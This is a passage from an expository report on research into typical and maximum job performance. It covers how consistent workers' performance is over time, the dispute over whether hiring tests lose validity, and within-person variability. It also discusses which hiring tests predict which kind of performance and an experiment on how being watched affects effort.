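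The figures probably overstate how stable most workers are. When a week was missing, Chomiak used the woman's figure from the week before, which makes neighboring weeks look more alike. She also left out 26 women who had changed jobs within the plant, because changing jobs strongly affected consistency, and she had no data on anyone who quit. The figures for the longest intervals come from few pairs of weeks, so the small rise among the folders and packers after two years may be due to chance.

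Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen pooled evidence from many jobs in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005). They separated *stability*, which is how well workers keep their rank in true performance, from *test-retest reliability*, which is how closely repeated measurements would agree if true performance had not changed. If the measure is equally reliable each year, the correlation between two years' records is reliability times stability. With a reliability of .50 and a stability of .70, for example, the correlation would be only .35, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the workers' ranking had mostly changed.

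Their estimates of stability over a year ranged from .67 to .85. Test-retest reliability ranged from .83 for subjective measures, such as ratings, in simple jobs to .50 for objective measures in complex ones. Correlations fell as the interval between measurements grew but leveled off above zero, as in Chomiak's curves.

Reliability is low in complex jobs even though workers in them differ more from one another, and larger differences are easier to measure. In 1990, Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that the standard deviation of output between workers, excluding sales jobs, was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. If both sets of estimates are right, each worker's results must also fluctuate much more in complex jobs. For example, a lawyer's billings depend on which cases come in that month, while the groceries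 a cashier handles change little from month to month.

### Dynamic criteria and the dispute over falling validity

In 1960, Edwin Ghiselli and Mason Haire reported on the production of newly hired taxi drivers over 18 weeks. Production in weeks far apart correlated a little less than production in weeks close together, but all the correlations were substantial. They objected to the practice of checking hiring tests against performance in the first weeks of work, because employers want people who will do well for years.

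Psychologists use the term *dynamic criteria* for job performance that changes in this way, but it covers several kinds of change. The group's average can rise or fall, as it did among Rothe's welders, whose output dropped by about a quarter when their incentive ended and later recovered. The ranking of the workers can change. So can the validity of a test. Here are four invented cashiers with their scores on a hiring test and their speeds in items per minute:

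| Cashier | Hiring test | Month 1 | Month 6, test still predicts | Month 6, test no longer predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Ben | 35 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Chloe | 30 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Dev | 25 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Average | | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Correlation with month 1 | | | .60 | .40 |
| Correlation with hiring test | | .80 | .80 | .00 |

In both versions of month 6, the average rises by the same amount and the cashiers change rank, but the test keeps all its validity in one version and loses it in the other. If speeds in the two months correlated perfectly, the test's correlation with speed couldn't change. With any lower correlation, evidence that workers change rank doesn't show that a hiring test has stopped working.

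In 1985 Gerald Barrett, Steven Caldwell and Ralph Alexander challenged the evidence for dynamic criteria. They attributed apparent declines in tests' validity to statistical artifacts: changes in how reliably researchers measured performance and in how much it varied between workers. If all workers eventually approach the fastest speed a machine allows, their scores bunch together, and this narrower range lowers a test's correlation with them. James Austin, Lloyd Humphreys and Charles Hulin published a critical reanalysis of the 1985 paper in 1989. In *Adding a Dimension* (1990), Hulin, Henry and Noon tested the artifact explanation on a larger body of studies.

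They gathered 54 sequences in which researchers had used the same test to predict performance at three or more points in time. Validity declined in 44 of them, and the average decline across all 54 was .15. Another 23 sequences correlated an early measure of performance or ability with later measures of the same thing, and the correlations declined in every sequence. If artifacts had caused the declines, correcting for them should have made the declines less steep, but it made them steeper in 27 of the 32 prediction sequences that had enough information for a correction.

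This counts against Barrett and his colleagues, but the size of the corrected decline is very uncertain. Only 14 sequences allowed both corrections. Their mean decline was .60, well above the median of .29, partly because one sequence had an implausible drop of 1.21. The reliability correction is also uncertain because about 90% of the studies reported no reliabilities, so Hulin and colleagues estimated them from the correlation between neighboring trials where they could. While people are learning a task, this method counts real changes in their ranking as random error. The correction then raises the early validities too much and makes the later decline look steeper.

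Many of the sequences also came from laboratory tasks such as keeping a stylus on a moving target, and others from flight training or college grades. The intervals ran from eight minutes to nearly 22 years. In 1989 Ackerman argued that falling validity was less general than Hulin's group believed. In the meta-analysis's own law school data, the validity of the admission test fell over three years, but the validity of undergraduate grades held steady or rose slightly. The Army also found that its ability tests still predicted technical proficiency in soldiers' second tour, which is another reason not to assume that every test loses its value. It seems safe to say that workers' rankings drift and that validity often, but not necessarily, declines as they do.

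Hulin and colleagues considered several explanations for the decline. Practice may change which abilities a task requires. For example, a new cashier has to remember codes, while an experienced one mainly needs quick hands. Or practice may change people's abilities, so that their scores from when they applied are out of date. Dunham tested these explanations in 1974 by retesting people's abilities after they had practiced a tracking task. The new scores predicted final performance better than the old scores did, which is consistent with people's abilities having changed. But the new scores predicted final performance less well than the old scores had predicted initial performance, so changing abilities explained only part of the decline.

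Humphreys proposed a social explanation, that people who know they are behind their group may try harder and those who are ahead may ease off. Mas and Moretti's supermarket data fit only the first half of this, since slow cashiers sped up beside fast colleagues but fast ones did not slow down beside slow ones. By this explanation, a test could lose its validity and still be useful to employers. If a store uses a test to hire fast people and their speeds then converge, the test will stop predicting who is fastest among them, but the group may remain faster than one hired without it.

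### How much one person varies, and why

From the 2000s researchers paid more attention to changes over hours, days and weeks. They split the variance in a set of performance records into two parts:

total variance = variance between workers' averages + average variance of each worker around her own average

The last term is *within-person variance*. *What if we took within-person performance variability seriously?* (Fisher, 2008) cites two studies that measured it. Stewart and Nandkeolyar tracked 167 salespeople for 26 weeks and found that 73% of the variance in their weekly sales was within persons. Fisher and Noble asked 121 employees to rate their own current performance five times a day for two weeks, and found that the share was 77%. Wiegand (2021) reports 69% from a study in her own laboratory. She also cites a review, *Within-person variability in job performance* (Dalal, Bhave and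 Fiset, 2014), for an average of 62% across 36 samples. In most of those samples, as in Fisher and Noble's, researchers prompted people repeatedly during their working lives.

Some of that within-person variation is random measurement error rather than a change in performance. A single hurried self-rating contains a lot of this error. Sales records avoid this problem, but a salesperson's figures also vary with the season and with what customers want.

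The correlations in Rothe's factories are higher than these percentages would suggest. If 73% of the variance is within persons and the fluctuations are independent, two single weeks should correlate about .27, the share of variance between persons. Rothe's medians of .48 to .85 would imply a within-person share of only 15% to 52%. The gap exists partly because factory work is more uniform than selling, and partly because a busy season that raises everyone's sales by the same amount adds to within-person variance without changing anyone's rank.

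Even a within-person share of 73% leaves room for a good measure of typical performance, provided that it covers enough weeks. With b for the share between persons, the reliability of an average over k weeks is

k × b / (1 + (k − 1) × b)

For 26 weeks and b = .27, this gives .91. Half a year of results is therefore a much more reliable measure of how good a salesperson is than a single week.

People also vary on tests that ask for their best. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (Vaughan and Birney, 2023) describes research in which adults took tests of vocabulary, reasoning and similar abilities on several occasions. Variability within persons was typically about half as large as variability between them (median ratio .54). The share of total variance within persons would be 23% if that ratio compares standard deviations, or 35% if it compares variances. Both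 figures are well below those for work. We would expect this if test conditions hold effort steady. But tests also hold the task steady, so we can't attribute the whole difference to motivation.

Researchers know more about how much performance varies than about why. Fisher lists effort, luck and fatigue as possible causes, along with conditions of work such as how hard and urgent the day's task is and whether other people have done their part. *Do Affective Dynamic Features Predict Job Performance?*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, examined mood in daily diaries from 597 workers, who took part for 51 days on average. Workers whose feelings varied more also varied more in how well they did their tasks and in how often they behaved badly at work. Causation may run in either direction, since a day when work goes badly can also worsen someone's mood.

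Vaughan and Birney say that, apart from the role of motivation, little is known about why a person's reasoning and other higher mental abilities vary. Sturman (2007), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Dynamic Performance Research*, judged that theories of changing performance were far from providing an unambiguous understanding of it. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have mostly studied short fluctuations and long-term change separately, although a bad month may be an example of either. Minbashian and Luppino (2014), in *Short-Term and Long-Term Within-Person Variability in Performance*, proposed a single model for both, based on a theory of how people's thoughts and feelings respond to situations.

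Murphy and DeShon gave reasons not to treat all disagreement between supervisors as error, and Fisher adds another. Because performance varies this way, supervisors who disagree may have seen the employee on different days. She supports this with Woehr and Miller's finding that raters agreed less about people whose performance varied more.

### The best day on record

The best result in a long record of a worker's performance meets none of the three conditions for maximum performance. Using it as her maximum, and her average as her typical performance, appealed to researchers who had such records because it needed no separate test.

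Suppose two cashiers each work 20 days, and their daily speeds follow a normal distribution. Elena averages 20 items a minute with a standard deviation of 1, and Farid averages 19.5 with a standard deviation of 3. The expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is the mean plus 1.87 standard deviations, so Elena's best day should be about 21.9 and Farid's about 25.1. Elena is faster on average and has a 56% chance of being faster on any given day, but someone who compared only their best days would think Farid had far more ability.

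The number of days matters too:

| Days recorded | Standard deviations above the mean | Elena's expected best | Farid's expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21.9 | 25.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 22.5 | 27.0 |

Neither cashier improves between the top row and the bottom row. A store that compared a part-timer's best day with a full-timer's would favor the full-timer even if the two workers were equally good.

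Whether Farid's 25.1 shows ability depends on why his speed varies. If he usually holds back and sometimes makes a full effort, his best day is a fair estimate of what he can do. If his speed depends on whether customers bring identical tins or loose vegetables, the figure mostly reflects a lucky shift. His record can help distinguish these explanations. A person's capacity has a ceiling, so if effort causes most of the variation, good days should cluster just below that ceiling, and recording more days should soon stop producing new bests. The example uses a normal distribution, which has no ceiling, so his best keeps rising as more days are recorded.

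Taking both measures from the same record also makes them correlate to some extent. Suppose that cashiers' true averages have a standard deviation of 2 items a minute. Each cashier's speed also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation that averages 2, varies across cashiers with a standard deviation of 0.7, and is unrelated to the cashier's average. Over 20 days, the best day and the recorded average will then correlate .78, even though no one has worked under test conditions. A high correlation of this kind therefore does not show that cashiers' speed on a timed cart would correlate with their speed in ordinary work.

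In 2007, Christopher Barnes and Frederick Morgeson used professional basketball's unusually complete records to study how organizations value typical performance, maximum performance and variability. According to Fisher, players whose shooting varied more from game to game earned lower salaries the following year. Teams may have good reason to pay for consistency. Fisher cites Jeffrey Kane's point that two employees with the same average are not worth the same if one occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

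Some of the variation in such records is due to chance. If a player makes 45% of his shots and takes five per game, his shooting percentage will vary from game to game by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With 20 shots per game, the standard deviation is about 11 points. Players who shoot less will therefore look more erratic, and they may also earn less because they play less. Salary analyses need to account for the number of shots before lower pay can be attributed to inconsistency.

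People who judge performance from memory may also give too much weight to the best episodes. Newman, Krzystofiak and Cardy found in a 1986 experiment, cited by Fisher, that greater variation in someone's performance, within a generally good or generally poor range, led to higher ratings. If the supermarket supervisors gave too much weight to cashiers' fastest moments, that would be another reason their ratings matched speed on the test cart more closely than they matched the register records.

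A person's best result may be a lasting characteristic, or it may be mostly a product of her average, her variability and luck. *Taxonomy of Short-Term within-Person Variability in Job Performance*, a Purdue dissertation, tested whether the mean, maximum, minimum and variability are distinct and whether each repeats over time. It used 10,315 reports from 237 full-time workers, whom the researcher contacted four times a day. The average response rate was 48%, which is a particular problem for measuring extremes, because a worker is likely to ignore a questionnaire when she is busiest, and she may be at her best then.

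## Which tests predict which performance: studies from 2001

An employer choosing a hiring test has to decide whether she cares more about workers' maximum or typical performance. If Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli were right about why the two differ, ability tests should predict maximum performance better than typical performance. Measures of motivation, and of traits that affect it, such as conscientiousness, should predict typical performance better.

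To check this, researchers have to compare how well the same test predicts both kinds of performance. Suppose an ability test correlates .40 with cashiers' speed on a timed cart and a conscientiousness questionnaire correlates .10. Ability matters more than conscientiousness on the cart, but that alone doesn't test the theory. According to the theory, the .40 should fall and the .10 should rise when the store replaces the cart times with register data for the same cashiers. DuBois and colleagues had looked only for the fall. From 2001, several groups looked for both changes.

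### Ability tests, work samples and ratings

Hunter had already reviewed hundreds of studies in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (1986). He concluded that general mental ability predicts supervisors' ratings, and predicts performance on work samples even better. We would expect this from the theory, because work samples measure maximum performance and ratings mainly measure typical performance.

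Cognitive ability can correlate much more strongly with hands-on tests than with supervisors' ratings. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) reanalyzed data from John Hunter's *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (1983). After correcting for random error in the performance measures, they found that ability correlated .49 with hands-on tests, across 11 studies, and .27 with supervisors' ratings, across 12.

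Hunter's own explanation was job knowledge rather than effort. In civilian jobs, ability correlated .80 with job knowledge, which in turn correlated .80 with performance. A mechanic who learns easily knows more about gearboxes, and a work sample on a gearbox shows this, but his supervisor may rarely see him use that knowledge. Ability would then predict the work sample better than the supervisor's rating, even if every mechanic worked at full effort all year.

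Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, collected 467 technical reports on an aptitude battery that the US Employment Service checked against job performance between 1950 and 1985. Some of the studies used production records, a criterion closer to the cashiers' register data. The observed and fully corrected correlations in the table are theirs. The middle column is the observed correlation divided by the square root of the reliability they give for each criterion.

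| Jobs and criterion | People | Observed | Corrected for error in the criterion | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium complexity: work samples | 562 | .31 | .34 | .55 |
| Medium complexity: supervisors' ratings | 17,977 | .27 | .32 | .44 |
| Medium complexity: production records | 357 | .21 | .24 | .37 |
| Low complexity: work samples | 137 | .25 | .27 | .40 |
| Low complexity: supervisors' ratings | 11,855 | .20 | .24 | .34 |
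| Low complexity: production records | 1,222 | .12 | .14 | .20 |

Ability predicted production records least well in both groups of jobs. Random error doesn't explain this, because the records were more reliable than the ratings (.78 against .70). Salgado and Moscoso suggest that ability may predict maximum performance better than typical performance, which fits this result. But differences in machines, materials and shifts would also lower the correlation, because they make output vary for reasons unrelated to the worker.

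The gap between work samples and ratings is less convincing in these data. It is only .02 or .03 before correction for range restriction, which widens it to .11 in medium-complexity jobs. The correction compares the workers in each study with the whole workforce, a practice Sackett's group has criticized because a firm's applicants may vary less than the workforce. The work-sample figure for simple jobs also comes from only two studies. Hunter's data therefore support the theory much more strongly than the employment service's do.

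### Soldiers and managers

Studies from 2001 onward set out to measure both typical and maximum performance. Ployhart, Lim and Chan (2001) related the Big Five personality traits of military recruits in Singapore to ratings of their leadership in typical and maximum conditions. They used a two-day assessment center to measure maximum performance.

The prediction about personality is harder to state for leadership. A shy recruit may be unable to rally a platoon even when assessors are watching and he tries his hardest. In that case, extraversion partly determines what he can do, and it should predict leadership in an assessment center as well as in the barracks. So a correlation between personality and maximum performance is a problem for the theory when the task is scanning groceries, but not necessarily when the task is leading people.

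In *Transformational leadership*, Lim and Ployhart (2004) studied 39 combat teams (276 soldiers) to see how leaders' personalities related to transformational leadership, a style of leading by inspiring people to pursue shared goals. Leaders who scored high on neuroticism or agreeableness received lower ratings for this style. Ratings of team performance in typical and maximum conditions correlated at only .18.

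With only 39 teams, the 95% confidence interval around .18 runs from about −.14 to .47, so the true correlation between team performance in the two settings could be zero or about as high as the .42 from the 2012 meta-analysis. A team's performance also depends on how its members work together, which may change under pressure even if each soldier's effort and skill do not.

Marcus, Goffin and colleagues came closer to a full test in 2007. They gave candidates for managerial jobs both ability tests and personality measures, and used supervisors' ratings to measure typical performance and an assessment center to measure maximum performance. Sample sizes ranged from 84 to 873 people, depending on the comparison. The ability tests correlated more strongly with the assessment center results than with the ratings, as predicted, while most of the personality measures correlated more strongly with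 the ratings.

The result fits the theory, but the two criteria differed in more than how hard the managers were trying. Assessment centers often include written cases that resemble an ability test. Supervisors' ratings partly reflect how pleasant someone is to work with, which personality questionnaires also cover. Each type of test could therefore have predicted the criterion with similar content, as ability and temperament tests did in Project A. Klehe and Latham add that Marcus and his colleagues measured the two kinds of performance at different times.

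Another 2007 study, by Witt and Spitzmüller, looked at characteristics of both workers and their situations and had a similar problem. According to Klehe and Latham, its measures of maximum and typical performance covered different aspects of performance. For example, if a programmer's maximum score reflects how well she writes code and her typical score reflects how helpful she is, a test that predicts the maximum score better may only be better at predicting coding than helpfulness. None of these studies had a manipulation check, so we also don't know whether people tried harder under the conditions labeled maximum.

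### Teamwork over a term and in one week

Klehe and Latham designed their research to avoid these problems. They studied students in the first term of an MBA program at a Canadian university and published the results in a 2006 paper on interviews and a 2008 paper on a wider set of tests.

The two interviews had nine matching questions each, all about working in a team. A *behavior description interview* asked what the student had done in team situations in the past. A *situational interview* described a dilemma and asked what the student would do, without making it obvious which answer the interviewers preferred. Two interviewers scored each answer against examples of good, acceptable and poor ones. The researchers ended up with 79 students because of a faulty e-mail system and the attacks of September 11, 2001, which prevented about forty scheduled interviews.

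In the 2006 paper, both interviews predicted typical performance significantly better than they predicted maximum performance. They also improved predictions of typical performance that already took maximum performance into account, so they provided information about students' ordinary teamwork that measuring their best teamwork did not.

For the 2008 paper, the researchers had ratings of up to 167 students. Typical performance was a student's teamwork in her study group over four months. Four or five members of the group rated her at the end of the term, and she had not known in advance that they would. Maximum performance was her teamwork in a five-day project that counted for 25% of the grade in one course. Her teammates' ratings made up a fifth of the project grade, and the instructor told students about these ratings and the need to do their best. Raters used the same 13 items both times,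 such as whether she coordinated upcoming work with the people involved in it. Nobody rated the same student for both the term and the project.

The two ratings correlated .34. Some of the disagreement must come from the raters, since different classmates can see the same person differently. The paper gives a reliability of .96, but this measures agreement among the 13 items, not among the raters. If each average of four or five classmates' ratings had a reliability of .65, for example, the corrected correlation would be .52.

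The students also took a multiple-choice test of their knowledge about teamwork and a test of *practical intelligence*, in which they judged how useful various strategies would be in typical situations from the program. The researchers used the GMAT, the business school admission test, as their measure of general mental ability. The tests correlated with performance as follows:

| Test | Students tested | Typical performance (term) | Maximum performance (project) |
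|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of teamwork | 157 | .32 | .40 |
| Practical intelligence | 120 | .24 | .38 |
| Situational interview | 79 | .41 | .25 |
| Behavior description interview | 79 | .34 | .11 |
| GMAT | 167 | .20 | .12 |

Results for four of the five tests matched the theory. Knowledge and practical intelligence predicted performance on the project better than performance over the term, and the interviews did the reverse. The difference for the GMAT was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, but chance could easily produce a gap of .08 in a sample of this size. The school had also selected students partly on their GMAT scores, which restricts the range of scores and lowers both correlations.

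The evidence for the interviews is weaker than it appears in the table. When the researchers used only students who had scores on every measure, the situational interview correlated .40 with typical performance and .37 with maximum performance, so the gap shrank from .16 to .03. The behavior description interview still correlated more strongly with typical performance (.34) than with maximum performance (.19).

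Klehe and Latham then fitted a statistical model that combined the two teamwork tests into one ability factor and the two interviews into one motivation factor. These are its standardized path coefficients, which show how much the criterion changes with one factor when the other stays the same:

| | Typical performance | Maximum performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .29 | .65 |
| Motivation | .33 | No path in the model |
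| Share of differences explained | 32% | 42% |

The direct effect of .29 understates how well an ability test would predict ordinary teamwork, because in the model ability also affects motivation, with a coefficient of .62. Adding this indirect effect gives .29 + (.62 × .33), or .49. So an employer who measured only ability, but measured it perfectly, could predict typical performance fairly well, though less well than maximum performance.

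In this model, maximum and typical performance are correlated only because ability affects both, so the same arithmetic implies a correlation of .65 × .49, or .32. The researchers observed .34, which is consistent with the model, though other models might fit equally well.

The researchers added a path from motivation to maximum performance, found that it was not statistically significant, and concluded that there was no link. But with interviews from only 79 students, they could easily have missed a modest one. The two factors are also harder to tell apart than the model implies. The two ability tests correlated .39 with each other, but one of them, the practical intelligence test, correlated .45 with the situational interview. This is not surprising, since both ask students to judge what to do in a described situation.

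The researchers asked students how aware they were of being evaluated, how often they did their very best and how focused they were. On a scale from 0 to 4, the answers averaged 3.16 for the project and 2.90 for the term, so the conditions had the intended effect, but it was small. First-year grades help decide who gets a good summer job, so these students were under pressure during the term too.

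Their average teamwork rating was also higher for the project, at 3.37 compared with 3.20. Better teamwork may not fully explain the difference, because teammates knew that their project ratings would affect one another's grades, and some may have rated generously.

The result that fits the theory worst is that the variance in the students' ratings fell only from .23 to .20 under evaluation, which was not statistically significant. If evaluation makes everyone try hard, differences in motivation should shrink, and so should the variance in performance. In the toy model from the start of the report, where ability and motivation vary equally, removing all differences in motivation would halve the variance. Disagreement among raters would hide some of the fall, but even if it made up half of the .23, the variance should have dropped to about .17.

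A weak manipulation could explain this result, but Klehe and Latham also reanalyzed earlier studies, including those by Witt and Spitzmüller and by Lim and Ployhart, and found that the variance often did not fall and sometimes rose. So tests of ability and motivation seem to predict the two kinds of performance roughly as the theory says, but its proposed mechanism for this pattern has little direct support. Maximum conditions might reduce differences in effort but add other differences, such as how well people cope with being watched.

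### Does the mismatch explain why tests predict jobs poorly?

Guion and Campbell blamed part of the low validity of hiring tests on the mismatch between full-effort tests and ordinary work. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, Sackett, Demeke and colleagues report an average observed correlation of .16 between general mental ability and job performance in this century's studies, which rises to .22 after correction. At .22, ability accounts for about 5% of the variance in performance. The corrected estimate for twentieth-century data is .31, and for years psychologists quoted .51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter.

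The MBA study gives a rough estimate of how much of the weakness comes from the mismatch, because the same students took the same tests and had both kinds of performance rated on the same scale. Switching from typical to maximum performance raised the correlation by .08 for the knowledge test and .14 for practical intelligence, but lowered it by .08 for the GMAT. The gains might be larger where conditions differ more, as they do between a timed cart and a month of shifts. In Hunter's data, the gap between hands-on tests and ratings was .22, but those criteria also differed in content.

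Ability also seems to affect supervisors' ratings in ways that work samples don't measure. Cucina and Hayes report results from a 2003 meta-analysis by Hayes and others. After correction for random error in the criteria, tests of quantitative reasoning correlated .53 with work simulations and .26 with supervisors' ratings. The simulations and ratings correlated .20 with each other, or about .28 after correction for error in both. If reasoning affected ratings only through the skills that the simulations measured, it should correlate about .15 with ratings (.53 × .28). The higher correlation of .26 suggests that supervisors also notice other things that able people do well, such as learning a new procedure, or that they give higher ratings to people who sound clever.

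The mismatch explanation also has trouble with the ranking of hiring methods. In Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, these are the estimated correlations with overall job performance, which researchers usually measure with supervisors' ratings:

| Hiring method | Estimated validity |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 |
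| Job knowledge test | .40 |
| Work sample | .33 |
| Assessment center | .33 |
| General mental ability, older data | .31 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire about behavior at work | .25 |
| General conscientiousness questionnaire | .21 |
| General emotional stability questionnaire | .09 |

Job knowledge tests, work samples and assessment centers all measure people at their best, yet they are among the better predictors of ratings that mainly reflect ordinary work. Questionnaires about typical behavior predict those ratings less well. If measuring people at their best were the main flaw in hiring tests, we would expect the questionnaires to do better. Questionnaires have their own weaknesses, though, since applicants can fake them and even honest people describe themselves imprecisely. An employer therefore can't improve her forecasts just by replacing a test of maximum performance with a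 questionnaire about typical behavior.

The better methods all concern the particular job. Sackett and colleagues draw this conclusion, and it also fits the finding that asking about conscientiousness at work predicts performance slightly better than asking about it in general. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence*, a commentary on their paper, proposes that validities vary so much between studies partly because tests differ in how closely what they measure matches what the criterion measures. This match in content may matter more than whether people try equally hard on the test and on the job.

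Structured interviews are the strongest evidence for Guion and Campbell's view. Klehe and Latham count them as tests of typical performance because they ask about choices, and these interviews top the ranking. But an interview also shows how well an applicant can talk when a job depends on it, so it isn't clear whether the applicant's choices or speaking ability predicts performance. The average validity is .42, but about 80% of the true validities in different settings should lie between .18 and .66.

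The mismatch also doesn't explain why recent estimates for mental ability are lower than older ones. In 1960, ability tests already measured people's best performance, and employers already relied on supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues relay another suggestion, that manufacturing jobs have become less common and teamwork more important. Supervisors may therefore give more weight to cooperation and helpfulness, which depend less on ability. Cucina and Hayes reply that work has also become more complex, which should make ability matter more. In the employment service's studies, the observed correlation between ability and ratings was indeed higher in the most complex jobs (.28) than in the simplest (.20). *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes that ability tests are much less valid than psychologists used to think.

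Both sides treat the distinction between typical and maximum performance as relevant. Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict typical performance less well than maximum performance, because effort also affects typical performance, and they think employers should choose deliberately which kind to select for. Cucina and Hayes question whether hands-on tests measure only maximum performance. They note that researchers often tell participants the results are for research only, which may make participants try less hard. They also point out that temperament correlated .26 with core technical proficiency in Project A. This second argument is weaker, because conscientious soldiers may have learned more about their jobs in the months before the test, and their scores would then reflect their temperament even if everyone tried equally hard during the test.

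Klehe and Latham recommend structured interviews for jobs where ordinary performance matters most, and tests of job knowledge for firefighters and other emergency workers, who have to perform at their best at critical moments. This is sensible advice, but forecasts remain imprecise even when the test suits the kind of performance being predicted. The two interviews asked about the same kind of teamwork that classmates in the same program rated within months, yet their scores correlated only .41 and .34 with typical performance. The better interview left more than 80% of the variation in students' typical performance unexplained.

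## Do the three conditions produce maximum performance? Experiments from 2003

Klehe and Latham's students reported only slightly more effort when someone evaluated them. But people may not know, or admit, how hard they work, so a record of what they did would be better evidence. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* reports a laboratory experiment in which software logged everything the participants did.

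The researchers asked 150 students to imagine that they worked for a computer retailer and had to find out what two competitors charged. After ten minutes' practice, some questionnaires and a 13-question knowledge test, each student spent 90 minutes looking up prices on the websites of two real shops. To make the work tiring, the researchers blocked the sites' search functions, so students had to click through catalogues and tell apart products such as two Philips monitors whose model numbers differed by one letter. The computers had games and open Internet access, and nothing stopped the students from using them. Eight students walked out and gave up their reward, and technical faults spoiled the data of another four, which left 138.

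After about 45 minutes, the experimenter returned, watched the student for five minutes and left. If a student asked, the experimenter said this was "just checking how you're doing". The researchers measured time on task by subtracting time in unrelated programs and pauses of more than 30 seconds. They also scored how efficiently each student searched. Students earned more points for staying with the same product, product group or shop from one search to the next, because this gave them less to remember.

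The last two columns of the table give the difference between the watched period and each unwatched one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Before the visit | Watched | After the visit | Watched against before | Watched against after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.70 | .49 | .36 |
| Time on task | 71% | 82% | 59% | .46 | 1.02 |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 | .25 | .64 |
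| Search efficiency | 1.27 | 1.22 | 1.37 | −.09 | −.31 |

Klehe and Anderson report far larger standardized differences, such as 6.65 for the rise in time on task from its level before the visit. That figure can't be right, because the rise was 11 percentage points and the standard deviation was 24. The printed values look like *t* statistics, which measure how sure we can be that a difference isn't due to chance and grow with sample size. Calculating *t* from the published means, standard deviations and correlations gives about 6.5 here. So the visit almost certainly coincided with a real change, but the change in output was moderate.

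Practice doesn't explain the change, because output fell again once the experimenter left. But the visit may simply have interrupted a boring afternoon, which is harder to rule out. Any visitor might have had the same effect, and the researchers had no comparison group that received an unrelated visit or no visit at all. A comparison group would also have helped to explain why time on task dropped to 59% afterwards. Boredom is the obvious reason, but Klehe and Anderson mention research suggesting that people lose interest in a task when they feel that someone is controlling them. If the visit had that effect, the students did less afterwards than they would have done without it.

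### Knowledge counted for more, but effort still counted

In theory, measures of ability should predict the watched results best, and measures of motivation should predict them worst. These are the correlations with prices per minute in each period:

| | Before the visit | Watched | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | .33 | .50 | .25 |
| Search efficiency in that period | .45 | .60 | .40 |
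| Time on task in that period | .59 | .41 | .55 |
| Clicks per minute in that period | .41 | .21 | .44 |
| Confidence with computers | .45 | .31 | .44 |
| Confidence with the Internet | .37 | .18 | .33 |
| Enjoyment of the task | .36 | .23 | .39 |

Every row changes in the predicted direction. Persistence, or how well students kept up their clicking rate, was the only measure that did not fit, because it was barely related to performance in any period. The knowledge test is the best evidence on ability, since students took it before the search began. The efficiency score is less independent because it comes from the same few minutes of searching as the performance it predicts.

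Klehe and Anderson conclude that the results largely confirm the model of Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, but the standard deviations fit it less well. According to the model, people differ less in motivation under evaluation. The students worked harder on average during the visit, but they still differed about as much in how hard they worked. Time on task had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points before the visit, 24 during it and 21 after it, and clicks per minute varied slightly more during the visit than at other times.

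The correlations with effort fell because performance became more varied. The standard deviation of prices per minute was 0.33 before the visit, 0.51 during it and 0.37 after it. A correlation depends on how much of the total variation a predictor explains, so it can fall even when the predictor matters just as much. The slope, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of performance and divided by that of the predictor, shows whether effort mattered less. It hardly changed. A student who spent ten percentage points more of her time on the task found about 0.08 more prices per minute before the visit, 0.09 more during it and 0.10 more after it. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the knowledge test found 0.11 more prices per minute before the visit, 0.26 more during it and 0.09 more after it.

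Knowledge therefore mattered more than twice as much to performance when people were watched, and time on task didn't matter much less. The slope for clicks did fall by about three-tenths compared with before the visit. Consistent with the theory, an employer who wants to identify knowledgeable people has reason to prefer the watched score. But the experiment doesn't support the theory's explanation that evaluation evens out effort. Klehe and Latham's students also varied about as much under evaluation as they did over the term.

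Kirk and Brown had already found in 2003 that motivation can matter under test. People's need for achievement and their confidence that they could do the work correlated with their results on a walk-through performance test, a kind of work sample. Kirk and Brown measured both after the test, so some people may have felt confident because they had just done well. Klehe and Anderson object that confidence also partly reflects ability, and that a single correlation can't show whether motivation matters less under test than at other times. Their own study avoids both problems, and motivation still mattered in it. When they combined all their measures to predict watched performance, time on task remained one of three useful predictors, along with search efficiency and knowledge. They think a test of pure ability may be difficult to create.

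Motivation also did not fully account for the gap between watched and unwatched performance. Klehe and Anderson predicted each student's unwatched results from her watched ones, then added the measures of effort and efficiency. For the period before the visit, only effort improved the prediction. For the period after it, search efficiency did too, so students differed in how efficiently they worked as well as in how hard they worked.

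### Did the watched minutes rank the students correctly?

Watched performance correlated .65 with performance before the visit and .49 with performance after it. The two unwatched periods correlated .73 with each other. Some of the disagreement between watched and unwatched performance is bound to come from random error, because a student found only about four prices in the five watched minutes, compared with about 30 in each unwatched period.

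Klehe and Anderson give reliabilities of .75 for performance before the visit, .69 during it and .67 after it. The correction for attenuation then produces these figures:

| Periods compared | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit and watched | .65 | .90 |
| Watched and after the visit | .49 | .72 |
| Before and after the visit | .73 | 1.03 |

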